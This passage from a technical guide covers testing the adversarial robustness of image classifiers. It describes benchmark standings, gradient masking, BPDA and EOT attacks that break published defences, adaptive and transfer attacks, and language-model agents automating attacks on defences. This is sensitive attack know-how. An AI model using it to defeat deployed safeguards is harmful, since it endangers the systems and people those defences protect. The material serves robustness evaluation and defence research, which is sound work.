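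The project's documentation demonstrates these attacks on 50 CIFAR-10 images and one adversarially trained network. The network classified 46 of the unaltered images correctly. A standard PGD attack left 29 correct (58%), APGD with cross-entropy left 27 (54%), and APGD with DLR then reduced that to 26 (52%). Each image accounts for two percentage points. The network's accuracy under attack on the full test set is 59.53%, and the difference from 52% is well within the sampling error of a test on 50 images.

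### The RobustBench standings

RobustBench ranks each network by the lowest accuracy that AutoAttack or any later attack has reduced it to. On 2 April 2026, its top five for CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 were as follows.

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Under AutoAttack | Best known figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, trained with 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
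| The same network with the MeanSparse add-on | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| WideResNet-82-8, trained with 300 million synthetic images | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, trained with 50 million synthetic images | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| WideResNet-70-16, trained with 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70.69% |

In late 2020 the top score was 65.87%, so the record has risen by about eight points in five years. An ordinary undefended network gets 94.78% of the unaltered images right and none of the attacked ones.

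The second row shows why the last column is needed. MeanSparse alters a trained network's internal features, and under AutoAttack it seems to add 1.6 points to the leading network's accuracy. A stronger attack that works around MeanSparse's gradients lowers accuracy to 73.10%, below that of the same network without MeanSparse. Similarly, adding MeanSparse to the fourth-placed network raises its accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08% under AutoAttack, but the stronger attack lowers it to 68.94%. The same happened on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. RobustBench lists 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% as the best known figure, compared with 42.66% for the network without MeanSparse.

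Such large corrections are rare. Of the 99 rows in the CIFAR-10 table, 83 show no attack that beats AutoAttack, and in 12 more the improvement is below 0.4 points. In the remaining four it ranges from 2 to 11 points, and all four networks contain an unusual component that the better attack worked around. Some rows may also be unchanged because nobody has tried very hard to beat AutoAttack. RobustBench limits the problem by accepting only networks that generally have non-zero gradients, give the same output every time and run no optimisation loop while classifying.

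For ImageNet, the perturbation limit is 4/255, half the limit for CIFAR-10. In mid-2024, the leading ImageNet entry on RobustBench had 59.56% accuracy under AutoAttack. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports that its largest network, trained on a web-scale collection of images, beat the earlier $\ell_\infty$ record by 11.4 points. That would mean about 71% if the earlier record was the 59.56%.

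The ranking doesn't include every claimed result. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports 74.97% on CIFAR-10, which is higher than the leader's score, but it isn't in the April 2026 table. Updates also seem to be infrequent. In August 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the project's last code change as 31 March. The top row is therefore the best result among submitted networks, and other networks may be more robust.

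### Which attacks come closest to the best known result

Nobody knows the true distance to the nearest error for most images, so researchers compare attacks with the best result any of them has achieved. AttackBench runs many attacks on the same networks with the same number of forward and backward passes, and for each image it keeps the smallest successful change any attack found. These distances give a curve of accuracy against $\epsilon$, which Scionis, Melis and colleagues call the attack frontier.

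An attack's optimality score measures how near its own curve comes to the frontier. Let $R$ be the accuracy on unaltered images multiplied by the limit at which the frontier reaches zero, $A$ the area under the attack's curve up to that limit, and $A^*$ the area under the frontier. Then

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{R - A}{R - A^*}.$$

If a network has 90% accuracy and the frontier reaches zero at 10 pixel steps, $R$ is 900. With areas of 450 for the attack and 400 for the frontier, the score is $(900 - 450)/(900 - 400)$, or 90%. The score is relative to the attacks in the comparison, so the best of them still gets a high score if they all miss the same errors.

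Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), summarise the results for 102 attacks on nine networks. APGD, DDN, PDPGD and σ-zero did consistently best on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. DDN, an $\ell_2$ attack, adjusts the direction and length of the change separately. PDPGD adjusts the relative weight of distance and misclassification during the attack, whereas Carlini and Wagner searched for it in separate runs. σ-zero minimises the number of altered values. APGD needed more computation than PDPGD, especially on ImageNet.

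The choice of software library made a larger difference than many choices of algorithm. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in ART. Cinà and colleagues trace such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the loss, and they also found attacks that crashed or mixed up class labels. A report should therefore name the library, its version and its settings as well as the attack.

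Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, asked which mixture of attacks comes closest to the frontier with a fixed number of passes per image. They chose from seven smallest-change attacks, including a version of APGD that adjusts its own limit. Starting with an empty mixture, their procedure repeatedly added whichever extra run or extension gave the largest gain in optimality per pass. They built the mixtures on 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images per network, at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image.

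Average optimality on the 13 networks rose from 97.8% at the smallest budget to 98.9% at the largest under $\ell_1$ (the sum of all the changes), from 98.8% to 99.6% under $\ell_2$, and from 99.3% to 99.6% under $\ell_\infty$. The next table shows how the budget affected the measured accuracy of four of those networks at the usual limits, with AutoAttack for comparison.

| Network and norm | AutoAttack (passes used) | 4,000 passes | 8,000 passes | 12,000 passes |
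|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez-Munoz, ImageNet, $\ell_2$ | 20.3% (2,204) | 16.8% | 15.7% | 15.5% |
| Rade, CIFAR-10, $\ell_1$ | 5.3% (733) | 7.0% | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| Cui, CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 67.8% (6,687) | 67.9% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| Engstrom, ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 32.2% (3,244) | 33.7% | 33.6% | 33.1% |

AutoAttack stops testing an image once an attack succeeds on it, so the number of passes it needs varies. Across all 30 networks, the number ranged from 183 to 7,566 and was highest for the robust networks.

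The advantage of the new mixtures depends on the norm. Under $\ell_2$, they matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks, by 1.5 points on average at the largest budget. Under $\ell_\infty$, by far the most common norm in published tests, they matched or beat it on only five, and AutoAttack's figure was lower by 0.2 points on average. On the Engstrom network, AutoAttack found more errors using about a quarter as many passes.

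The mixtures do better on the optimality scores, matching or beating AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 networks under $\ell_\infty$. The comparison may favour them in two ways. The frontier comes from the same pool as the mixtures, so an error that only AutoAttack finds doesn't count towards it. Scionis and colleagues also measured AutoAttack at ten limits and joined the points with straight lines, because each run gives accuracy at only one limit. AutoAttack therefore remains a good first choice for an $\ell_\infty$ test at one limit, but the newer mixtures find more errors for $\ell_2$ or for a whole curve.

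### Checking convergence

An attack has converged when more computation of the same kind finds no further errors. The tester should check the code before checking for convergence. On the linear example, a correct $\ell_\infty$ attack must reach a margin of −0.05, and a correct smallest-change attack must return about 0.086. The tester should then attack a public network with a known result, such as one from RobustBench, and compare the two results. The code should also keep the best point from the whole run, because the last one may be worse. AttackBench found that many libraries don't keep the best point.

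The tester can then double the number of steps until the count of surviving images stops falling. Suppose the tester starts with 1,000 images, and 540 survive 100 steps, 521 survive 200, 519 survive 400 and 519 survive 800. More steps no longer help, but new starting points might. If ten restarts bring the count down to 511 and switching the loss from cross-entropy to the margin brings it to 498, the plateau at 519 was a limit of that one attack. An image broken in any run counts as broken, so adding runs cannot raise the count of survivors.

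The mixtures from *Adversarial Frontiers* suggest that, on these networks, extra computation helps more when it goes to restarts than to longer runs. Under $\ell_\infty$, the procedure could have given each run up to 1,000 passes, but it stopped the main APGD runs at 700 passes, or 350 steps. It used 8,700 of the 12,000 passes in the largest mixture for restarts.

Partial results can save work when the tester only wants to choose between two networks. Scionis and colleagues propose attacking a new candidate with 4,000 passes first and rejecting it if its curve already lies below that of an established network attacked with 12,000. More passes can only lower the candidate's curve, so it would still lie below the established network's. The comparison holds only for this mixture of attacks, although they present it as conclusive. The established network's curve is also an upper bound, and a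 better attack might lower it below the candidate's.

An attack that has converged can still miss errors. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Engstrom and colleagues, the $\ell_\infty$ mixture left 51.6%, 51.5% and 51.5% of images correctly classified at its three budgets, so it appeared to have converged. AutoAttack left 51.0% with less than half the largest budget. The tester should therefore add a different kind of attack once the first levels off, and report how many new errors it finds. Every attack in the pool of Scionis and colleagues follows gradients, so if a defence makes the gradients useless, they can all level off at an accuracy that is far too high.

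## When white-box results mislead: masked gradients and adaptive attacks

Gradient masking makes the gradients of a network or defence useless to an attack without removing the adversarial examples. PGD and other gradient attacks then stall, so the network looks robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that results from how a defence is built. They trace it to three causes, each with its own remedy: steps with no usable derivative, randomness, and gradients that vanish or explode over a long computation.

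### Steps without a derivative

Many defences alter the input before the network classifies it, for example by compressing an image or reducing its number of colours. Suppose a defender rounds every input value to the nearest 0.1 before computing the linear margin from the previous section, with weights $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$. Rounding leaves the input $(0.3, 0.5, 0.4)$ unchanged, so its margin is still 0.30. Any value that an attacker changes by less than 0.05 rounds back to the original. The derivative of the margin with respect to every input value is therefore zero, and PGD started at this input never moves.

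Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, keeps the rounding when it computes the output but replaces it with a smooth stand-in when it computes the gradient. Rounding moves a value by at most 0.05, so the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, is a good enough stand-in. If $g$ is the rounding step and $f$ the classifier, the approximation is

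$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\,\big|_{u = g(x)}.$$

For the margin, the right-hand side is simply $w$. With steps of 0.04 against the signs of the weights, the attack goes as follows.

| Step | Input | After rounding | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.30, 0.50, 0.40) | (0.3, 0.5, 0.4) | 0.30 |
| 1 | (0.26, 0.54, 0.36) | (0.3, 0.5, 0.4) | 0.30 |
| 2 | (0.22, 0.58, 0.32) | (0.2, 0.6, 0.3) | −0.05 |

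The error is 0.08 from the original input, inside the limit of 0.1, and a change slightly above 0.05 in the same direction would have been enough to cause an error. Without rounding, the nearest error was 0.086 away. For this input, the defence brought the nearest error closer and also kept PGD from finding it.

BPDA should use the stand-in only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it on both passes, their attacks became much weaker or failed completely. BPDA tends to need more iterations because each step uses an approximate gradient.

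The identity function works as a stand-in for a defence in BPDA only if the defence leaves the input roughly unchanged. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. For this defence, Athalye and colleagues used a stand-in that replaces each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that JPEG compression and blurring stay close to the identity, but that defences based on diffusion models (image generators trained to remove noise) noticeably change even unattacked images. BPDA with the identity is much less effective against these diffusion-based defences.

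### Randomness

If a defence draws new random numbers for every input, its gradient is different each time. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over $k$ draws $r_1, \dots, r_k$ of that randomness:

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_r[f_r(x)] \approx \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f_{r_i}(x).$$

If the true average gradient for one pixel value is 0.1, and single draws vary around it with a standard deviation of 1, one draw has the correct sign 54% of the time. Averaging 100 draws raises that to 84% but takes 100 times as much computation per step.

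Athalye and colleagues used EOT on a defence that randomly sets some neurons to zero, which its developers had tested only with a single-step gradient attack. With ten random draws per step, EOT reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a perturbation limit of 0.031 (about 8/255). The developers of another defence, which randomly resizes and pads images, had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". EOT broke that defence too, even when an attack counted as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

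That criterion is stricter than most attackers need. If a randomised network classifies an altered image correctly on 60% of draws, it will usually pass a test that uses one draw per image. An attacker who can submit the same image five times has a 92% chance of causing at least one error. A report on a randomised defence should therefore state how many draws it used per image and how many had to be misclassified for an attack to count as successful.

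Averaging reduces random noise, but, as *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) points out, it can't remove a fixed bias in the gradient's direction. Other defences are designed to make the average uninformative. In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) put a randomised set of small filters in front of a network and train them so that their gradients disagree. They report that the defence withstands both BPDA and EOT, but their theoretical argument covers only perturbations computed on a single filter. An EOT attacker uses all the filters, and making their gradients orthogonal slows that attack without stopping it. With four orthogonal gradients of equal length, a step along the average still lowers the margin through every filter, at half the rate of a step of the same $\ell_2$ length aimed at one filter alone.

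### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Some defences clean an image in a long loop, and backpropagation multiplies the gradient by a factor for each pass. Over 100 passes, a factor of 0.5 shrinks the gradient to about $10^{-30}$ of its original size, and a factor of 1.5 makes it about $4 \times 10^{17}$ times larger.

Athalye and colleagues avoid differentiating through the loop by searching over a different variable, $z$. They write the input as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ is differentiable and produces only inputs that the cleaning step $g$ leaves unchanged, so $g(h(z)) = h(z)$. The attack then needs only the gradient of $f(h(z))$.

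Defense-GAN, for instance, replaces each image with the closest one that an image generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues searched the generator's own outputs and found adversarial examples, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The real version finds the closest image only approximately, and it altered these examples enough that they were no longer adversarial. An attack with BPDA succeeded on 45% of the images.

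In an ordinary network whose probabilities round to one, the margin and DLR losses described earlier are the remedy.

A tester can't rule out gradient masking by reading the code, because it can occur without a suspicious component. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes severe masking in a fully differentiable network.

### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed several kinds of behaviour that suggest masking. The table covers the main ones.

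| Warning sign | What it shows | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| A black-box attack finds more errors than a white-box attack | The white-box attack missed errors that exist | The cause, which could also be a bug or too few steps |
| More steps don't find more errors | The attack has levelled off | Whether it is stuck or the network is robust, unless a one-step attack does better |
| Success stays below 100% with unlimited $\epsilon$ | The attack is failing, because it may turn the image into anything | Whether an attack that does reach 100% also works at a small $\epsilon$ |
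| Random search finds errors that the gradient attack missed | The gradient attack is failing, even close to the original input | Anything reassuring if random search finds nothing |

Step counts are the easiest sign to misread, because accuracy can stay stable under longer attacks even when gradients are masked. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) raised the number of attack steps from 10 to as many as 500. The accuracy of two earlier training methods dropped sharply, so the short attacks had overestimated their robustness. The accuracy of the paper's own method stayed higher and more stable, which the paper treats as evidence against masking. But the rounding classifier above would also be stable, since PGD makes no progress against it in 10 steps or 500.

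The test with unlimited $\epsilon$ takes little compute, and a failure is hard to dismiss. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which attacks classifiers for marks on ballots, allowed every pixel to take any value. One iterative attack with the cross-entropy loss still left 16% of the images correctly classified, when it should have left none.

Random search works on small problems. For the rounding classifier, a random point within the limit has a 1 in 64 chance of being misclassified, so 100 samples have a 79% chance of including at least one error. But on an image with thousands of values, random changes mostly cancel out, and random search may find nothing even with the 100,000 samples that Athalye and colleagues suggest and a network that has many adversarial examples.

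When a stronger attack does less damage than a weaker one, masked gradients are not the only possible explanation. Kang and Baek (2026), in *Fluently Lying*, attacked a network that finds objects in photographs. Ten steps of PGD lowered its accuracy score from 0.528 to 0.042, while a stronger attack with 100 steps lowered it only to 0.056. Kang and Baek argue that the gradients were fine. The attack's loss was the network's total confidence in its detections, rather than the accuracy score that the test reported. The stronger attack did better on that loss, removing 89% of the detections compared with 29% for the weaker one.

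### Adaptive attacks: the 2018 and 2020 re-tests

An adaptive attack is one the tester designs for the particular defence under test. Athalye and colleagues built such attacks for nine defences accepted at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2018. All nine claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one, Defense-GAN, partly. The table gives before-and-after figures for four of the defences.

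| Defence | Remedy | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (CIFAR-10) | BPDA | 50% | 0% |
| Image transformations such as JPEG compression (ImageNet) | BPDA and EOT | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | EOT | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model (CIFAR-10) | BPDA | 46% | 9% |

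The two defences without obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues couldn't reduce the accuracy claimed for either. Madry and colleagues, who developed one of them, had already run all the checks for masking.

The original results for thermometer encoding contained a warning sign. With adversarial training added, the network had 80% accuracy under the developers' white-box attack but only 67% under a transfer attack. BPDA lowered accuracy to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The weak white-box attack had probably damaged the training as well as the test, because a network can't learn to resist adversarial examples that its training attack fails to find.

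Developers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had already undergone some adaptive testing. The attacks reduced every defence's accuracy to well below the claimed figure and left most no more robust than an undefended network.

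Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. Many developers had tested their defences by reusing an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting it. Tramèr's team instead read each paper and its code, guessed why the original test might have missed errors, wrote a loss function based on that guess, and revised it after each failure. Their final attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried.

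Besides masked gradients, several tests also had the mismatch between loss and errors described earlier. For example, an attack on a defence that rejects suspicious inputs might maximise the sum of a wrong class's score and a score for getting past the detector. The attack can reach a very high total by raising the wrong class's score alone, and the detector may still reject the image. A different goal often works better, such as making the network's internal values match those of an unaltered photograph from another class.

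Where a defence's design made gradients useless, Tramèr and colleagues sometimes switched to black-box methods within a white-box test. One of the thirteen defences keeps only the $k$ largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the input can change which values are kept and make the output jump. An attack that uses only the output scores doesn't need the output to be smooth.

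Later defences have also done much worse under adaptive attacks. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested a defence that combines a network's internal features over several noisy copies of an image. Standard adaptive methods reduced its accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. An earlier version of their report gave wrong results because a bug let the attack make changes ten times larger than the limit. Testers should therefore measure the change in every adversarial example after the attack finishes. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that defences meant to protect training data from reconstruction were also often tested with fixed attacks, and that simple adaptations recovered substantially more of the data.

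### Masking that training produces

TRADES is a widely used form of adversarial training that penalizes, with weight $\beta$, any difference between the network's output on an image and its output on an attacked copy. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-100 that differed only in their random seeds, and some of the networks had masked gradients.

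| Network | Unaltered images | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack (black-box) | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular seed | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable seed | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

A developer who chose between these two networks by their PGD results would pick the one with about half the other's accuracy under AutoAttack. AutoAttack detects the problem mainly because it includes Square Attack. None of AutoAttack's three gradient attacks alone reduced the unstable network's accuracy below 18%.

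Li and colleagues called a network unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. With $\beta = 3$, a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1, 7 of 10 runs produced an unstable network. Doubling the batch size reduced this to 0 of 10, while lowering $\beta$ to 1 raised it to 10 of 10. They explain the instability as the network overfitting to the attack used in training and learning to make gradients unhelpful instead of becoming robust. In some epochs, accuracy was higher on attacked training images than on unaltered ones.

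They track the problem during training with a measure called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). For a point $x_k$ at which an attack has stopped, it is

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x_k) = \max_{x' \in N_\epsilon(x)} \; (x' - x_k) \cdot \nabla_x L(x_k),$$

the largest further increase in loss that the gradient predicts within the limit. In the linear example without rounding, with $L = -m$, it is 0.35 at the original input and 0 once the attack has moved every value by the full 0.1. A high value means that the attack stopped too early. When FOSC rises past a threshold, Li and colleagues add random noise to the training images, which is meant to bring the network back to normal. Such a measure has the further advantage of giving a degree of masking, where most tests, as *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) complains, give only a yes or no.

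### Diffusion-based purification

Diffusion-based purification adds random noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to remove it over many steps, in the hope of removing the adversarial change too. It is awkward to attack because the process is random and long, computing an exact gradient takes a lot of memory, and the identity function is a poor substitute for the process when approximating the gradient.

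Early tests overestimated the robustness of diffusion-based purification. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that AutoAttack was less effective against these defences than plain PGD with EOT. *ADBM* (2024) judged the existing adaptive tests of DiffPure, the best-known purifier, insufficient. Its own test combined exact gradients with many random draws, and saved memory by recomputing intermediate values instead of storing them. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) removed randomness as an obstacle to the attacker and concluded that these defences mostly hide the effective directions of attack and do little to remove the adversarial change. *DiffAttack* (2023) found that purifiers with few steps are vulnerable, and attributed this partly to their gradients being easier to compute.

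DiffBreak, by Kassis and colleagues (2025), is the most damaging of these attacks. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that it showed purification collapses once the attacker computes the gradients correctly and samples enough of the randomness, even if the defence takes a majority vote over several runs. *TARO* (2026) tested two standard purifiers on CIFAR-10 against DiffBreak's low-frequency version, which makes smooth changes that are hard for a denoiser to remove. Both fell to 0.0%. This figure isn't comparable with results at 8/255, because the attack limits changes by a measure of visual similarity instead of an $\ell_p$ norm. *TARO*'s own purifier remained substantially more robust in the same test, but the test averaged over 20 random draws, and Talluri recommends at least 50 for randomised defences.

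### MeanSparse and the limits of the checklist

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), the add-on whose apparent gains on RobustBench later disappeared, works much like the rounding example. It computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each internal feature over the training images. If a feature's value lies within $\alpha\sigma$ of $\mu$, the add-on replaces it with $\mu$, so the derivative is zero inside that band. It leaves other values unchanged. If the values follow a bell curve and $\alpha$ is 0.25, about 20% of them fall inside the band.

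Amini and colleagues acknowledge that MeanSparse masks gradients, and they took reasonable precautions. They ran black-box attacks, which still showed an improvement, and an adaptive attack designed around the add-on's position and the mean values it used. The adaptive attack lowered accuracy only slightly, and they concluded that most of the gain was real. But the later CIFAR-100 result of 42.25%, which RobustBench credits to APGD with BPDA, erased the gain. Amini and colleagues may have made the problem worse by choosing the $\alpha$ with the highest accuracy under attack. If the attack suffers from masking, that procedure favours values that mask more.

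The case also shows why passing the checklist proves little. Each check compares an attack's results with those of another attack, or of the same attack run for longer or at a larger limit. A discrepancy proves that an attack missed something, but if all the attacks miss the same errors, their results agree and the model passes.

### Can testers automate adaptive attacks?

No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen of the defences Tramèr and colleagues studied, and they concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Language models that write and run code have since made it possible to test this conclusion experimentally.

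*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) contains 51 implementations of published defences, mostly in messy research code, and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. A language-model agent had to write an attack on each defence, and succeeded if the attack cut accuracy to less than half the original. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent broke 18 of the 24 course defences (75%) but only about 13% of the published ones. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it broke 13 of the 24 (54%) and 11 of the 51 (22%).

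The agent worked in stages, which let Carlini and colleagues see where it got stuck. Of the 51 real defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 to run in the required form and made 22 differentiable. It found a useful one-step attack on 13 and a working iterative attack on 11. In one failed attempt, it replaced a step that had no derivative with an invented gradient, the sum of the input pixels, which bears no relation to the step. The agent never found a fix when an iterative attack failed because of obfuscated gradients. Both models date from early 2025 or before, so these figures probably understate what current ones can do. Two 2026 papers on language-model security report more success. In *Claudini*, agents devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, though they did much worse without a library of earlier methods. In *AutoDojo*, automated attacks got through four of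 five defences that had held against fixed attacks.

Talluri's AUTO-ART automates the diagnosis as well. Before running any compute-intensive attack, it screens a network with FOSC and with an index of how well the network separates the classes internally, which is about 30 times faster to compute. Talluri reports that the screening correctly identified masking in 92% of the configurations it flagged. That figure doesn't cover masked networks the screening failed to flag. If it flagged 50 networks and 46 of them were masked, it would score 92% even if it had missed another 54 masked networks.

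FOSC alone misses some cases of gradient masking. On the rounding classifier, the true gradient is zero at every point PGD evaluates, so FOSC is also zero, which normally indicates that an attack has fully converged. A tester who relied on FOSC would accept PGD's result, even though the table above shows an error reached in two steps.

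## Black-box tests without queries: transfer from a surrogate

A transfer test does not require the target's gradients or scores. The tester runs a gradient attack on a surrogate, usually a public network for the same task or one trained for the purpose, and then submits each altered image to the target once. The target's output shows whether the attack worked but is not used to guide the search.

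The linear example from the white-box tests shows how an attack can transfer only partly. The target has weights $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$ and a margin of 0.30 at the input $(0.3, 0.5, 0.4)$. Suppose the surrogate's margin is $2x_1 - x_2 - 0.5x_3 + 0.4$, which is also 0.30 at that input. The two networks' weights differ only in the sign of the third. With an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.1, the best attack on the surrogate moves the input to $(0.2, 0.6, 0.5)$ and lowers the surrogate's margin to −0.05. The target's margin there is 0.05, so it still classifies the input correctly, although an attack using its own gradient would have succeeded.

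When an input has many values, a surrogate that only partly agrees with the target can still produce an effective attack. In the earlier example, the margin had 3,072 weights of size 0.01 and the limit was 8/255. If the surrogate has the right sign for a share $q$ of those weights, the attack lowers the target's margin by $0.96(2q-1)$. At $q = 0.6$ the drop is 0.19, about eleven times the typical effect of random noise.

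### Why adversarial examples transfer

Two random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that a strong correlation between two networks' adversarial directions is therefore very unlikely to arise by chance. Such a correlation implies transfer, though transfer can happen without it. The proposed explanations of transfer differ mostly over what the networks have in common.

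One possible explanation for transfer is that different models have similar decision boundaries. In 2017, Tramèr and others counted the perpendicular directions in which a small step causes an error. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) reports that they found a 25-dimensional space of such directions on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. If two networks' spaces overlap, a change chosen from one has a fair chance of lying in the other. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), they also found that two models' boundaries were on average closer to each other than to the inputs, even for adversarially trained models, so a change that crosses one boundary will often cross the other. But they also constructed a counterexample, which *Adversarial Examples* (2017) cites as a reason to doubt that transfer is an inherent property of deep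 networks.

Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that different networks learn the same "non-robust features", patterns in the training images that predict the label but that people can't see. An attack that alters these patterns therefore fools all the networks that learned them.

*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that examples may transfer easily from network A to network B but poorly from B to A. Shared boundaries and shared features don't easily explain this asymmetry, because the distance between two boundaries and the overlap between two sets of features are the same in both directions. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, name two factors that do depend on the direction: the target's inherent vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity. A complex surrogate may have a rough loss surface,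 where the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the gradient nearby. *Understanding and Enhancing* found that this roughness harms transfer, and recommended averaging the gradient over neighbouring points.

The evidence for most of these theories is thin. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) lists ten theories and the experiments behind them. The experiments for gradient similarity and for shared subspaces both used MNIST and the one-step FGSM attack, and the experiments for five of the ten theories included no defended target. The paper also measures gradient similarity directly, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The gradients of defended targets aligned better with those of defended surrogates than with those of ordinary ones, even across very different architectures. This supports the gradient account, but the feature account predicts much the same result, since adversarial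 training discourages a network from relying on fragile patterns.

### Choices that change the result

In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran more than a hundred transfer attacks under one protocol, with 1,000 ImageNet-style images and an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 16/255. The table shows a selection, with ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, as the surrogate. The third column gives the average result for four vision transformers, which have a quite different architecture.

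| Attack | ResNet-50 itself | Four transformers (mean) | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 49.2% | 16.0% | 40.0% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 12.3% | 39.7% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 22.8% | 40.6% |
| Momentum and random resizing | 98.7% | 40.5% | 41.4% |
| Momentum, four surrogates jointly | 99.4% | 54.4% | 43.4% |
| Search for flat regions (MEF) | 99.3% | 81.6% | 47.6% |
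| Fine-tuned surrogate (DRA) | 94.3% | 82.0% | 70.8% |
| Random operators and noise (OPS) | 99.8% | 94.8% | 60.9% |

Increasing the attack from one step to ten doubles its success on the surrogate but lowers it on the transformers. The longer attack fits peculiarities of ResNet-50 that the other networks don't share, and most of the later methods are designed to prevent this.

Momentum accumulates past gradients:

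$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_t, y)\|_1},$$

and the attack steps along the sign of $g_{t+1}$, where $\mu$ sets how slowly old gradients fade. Components that keep changing sign cancel out, while persistent ones build up. Random resizing and padding serve a similar purpose, because a change that works only at one exact alignment of the pixels stops paying off.

Attacks on flat regions look for a point where the loss stays high all around. One version solves

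$$\max_{x' \in N_\epsilon(x)} \; \min_{\|n\|_\infty \le \epsilon_n} L(x' + n, y),$$

which picks the point with the best worst case nearby. The idea is that the target's loss surface resembles the surrogate's with some displacement, and a broad plateau survives displacement better than a narrow peak. Results on whether flatness itself causes the improvement conflict, as Djilani's group notes.

With several surrogates, the tester averages their probabilities, scores or losses and attacks the average. Attacking four convolutional networks together raised the momentum attack's success rate on the transformers from 22.8% to 54.4%. Attacks also transfer better when the surrogate resembles the target. With ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, the momentum attack's success rate was 57.9% on VGG-16, another convolutional network, and 14.5% on the transformer ViT. *Adversarial Examples* ranks transfer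 as easiest between networks with the same architecture but different training data, harder between different architectures, and hardest between different tasks.

Wang and colleagues count every misclassified image as a success, including images the target got wrong before the attack. Those images probably account for most of the successes in the last column, where the rate stays near 40% for most attacks. DRA, which fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients better match the distribution of real images, reaches 70.8%, so it probably adds about 30 percentage points to the error rate of a network that most attacks seemed not to affect.

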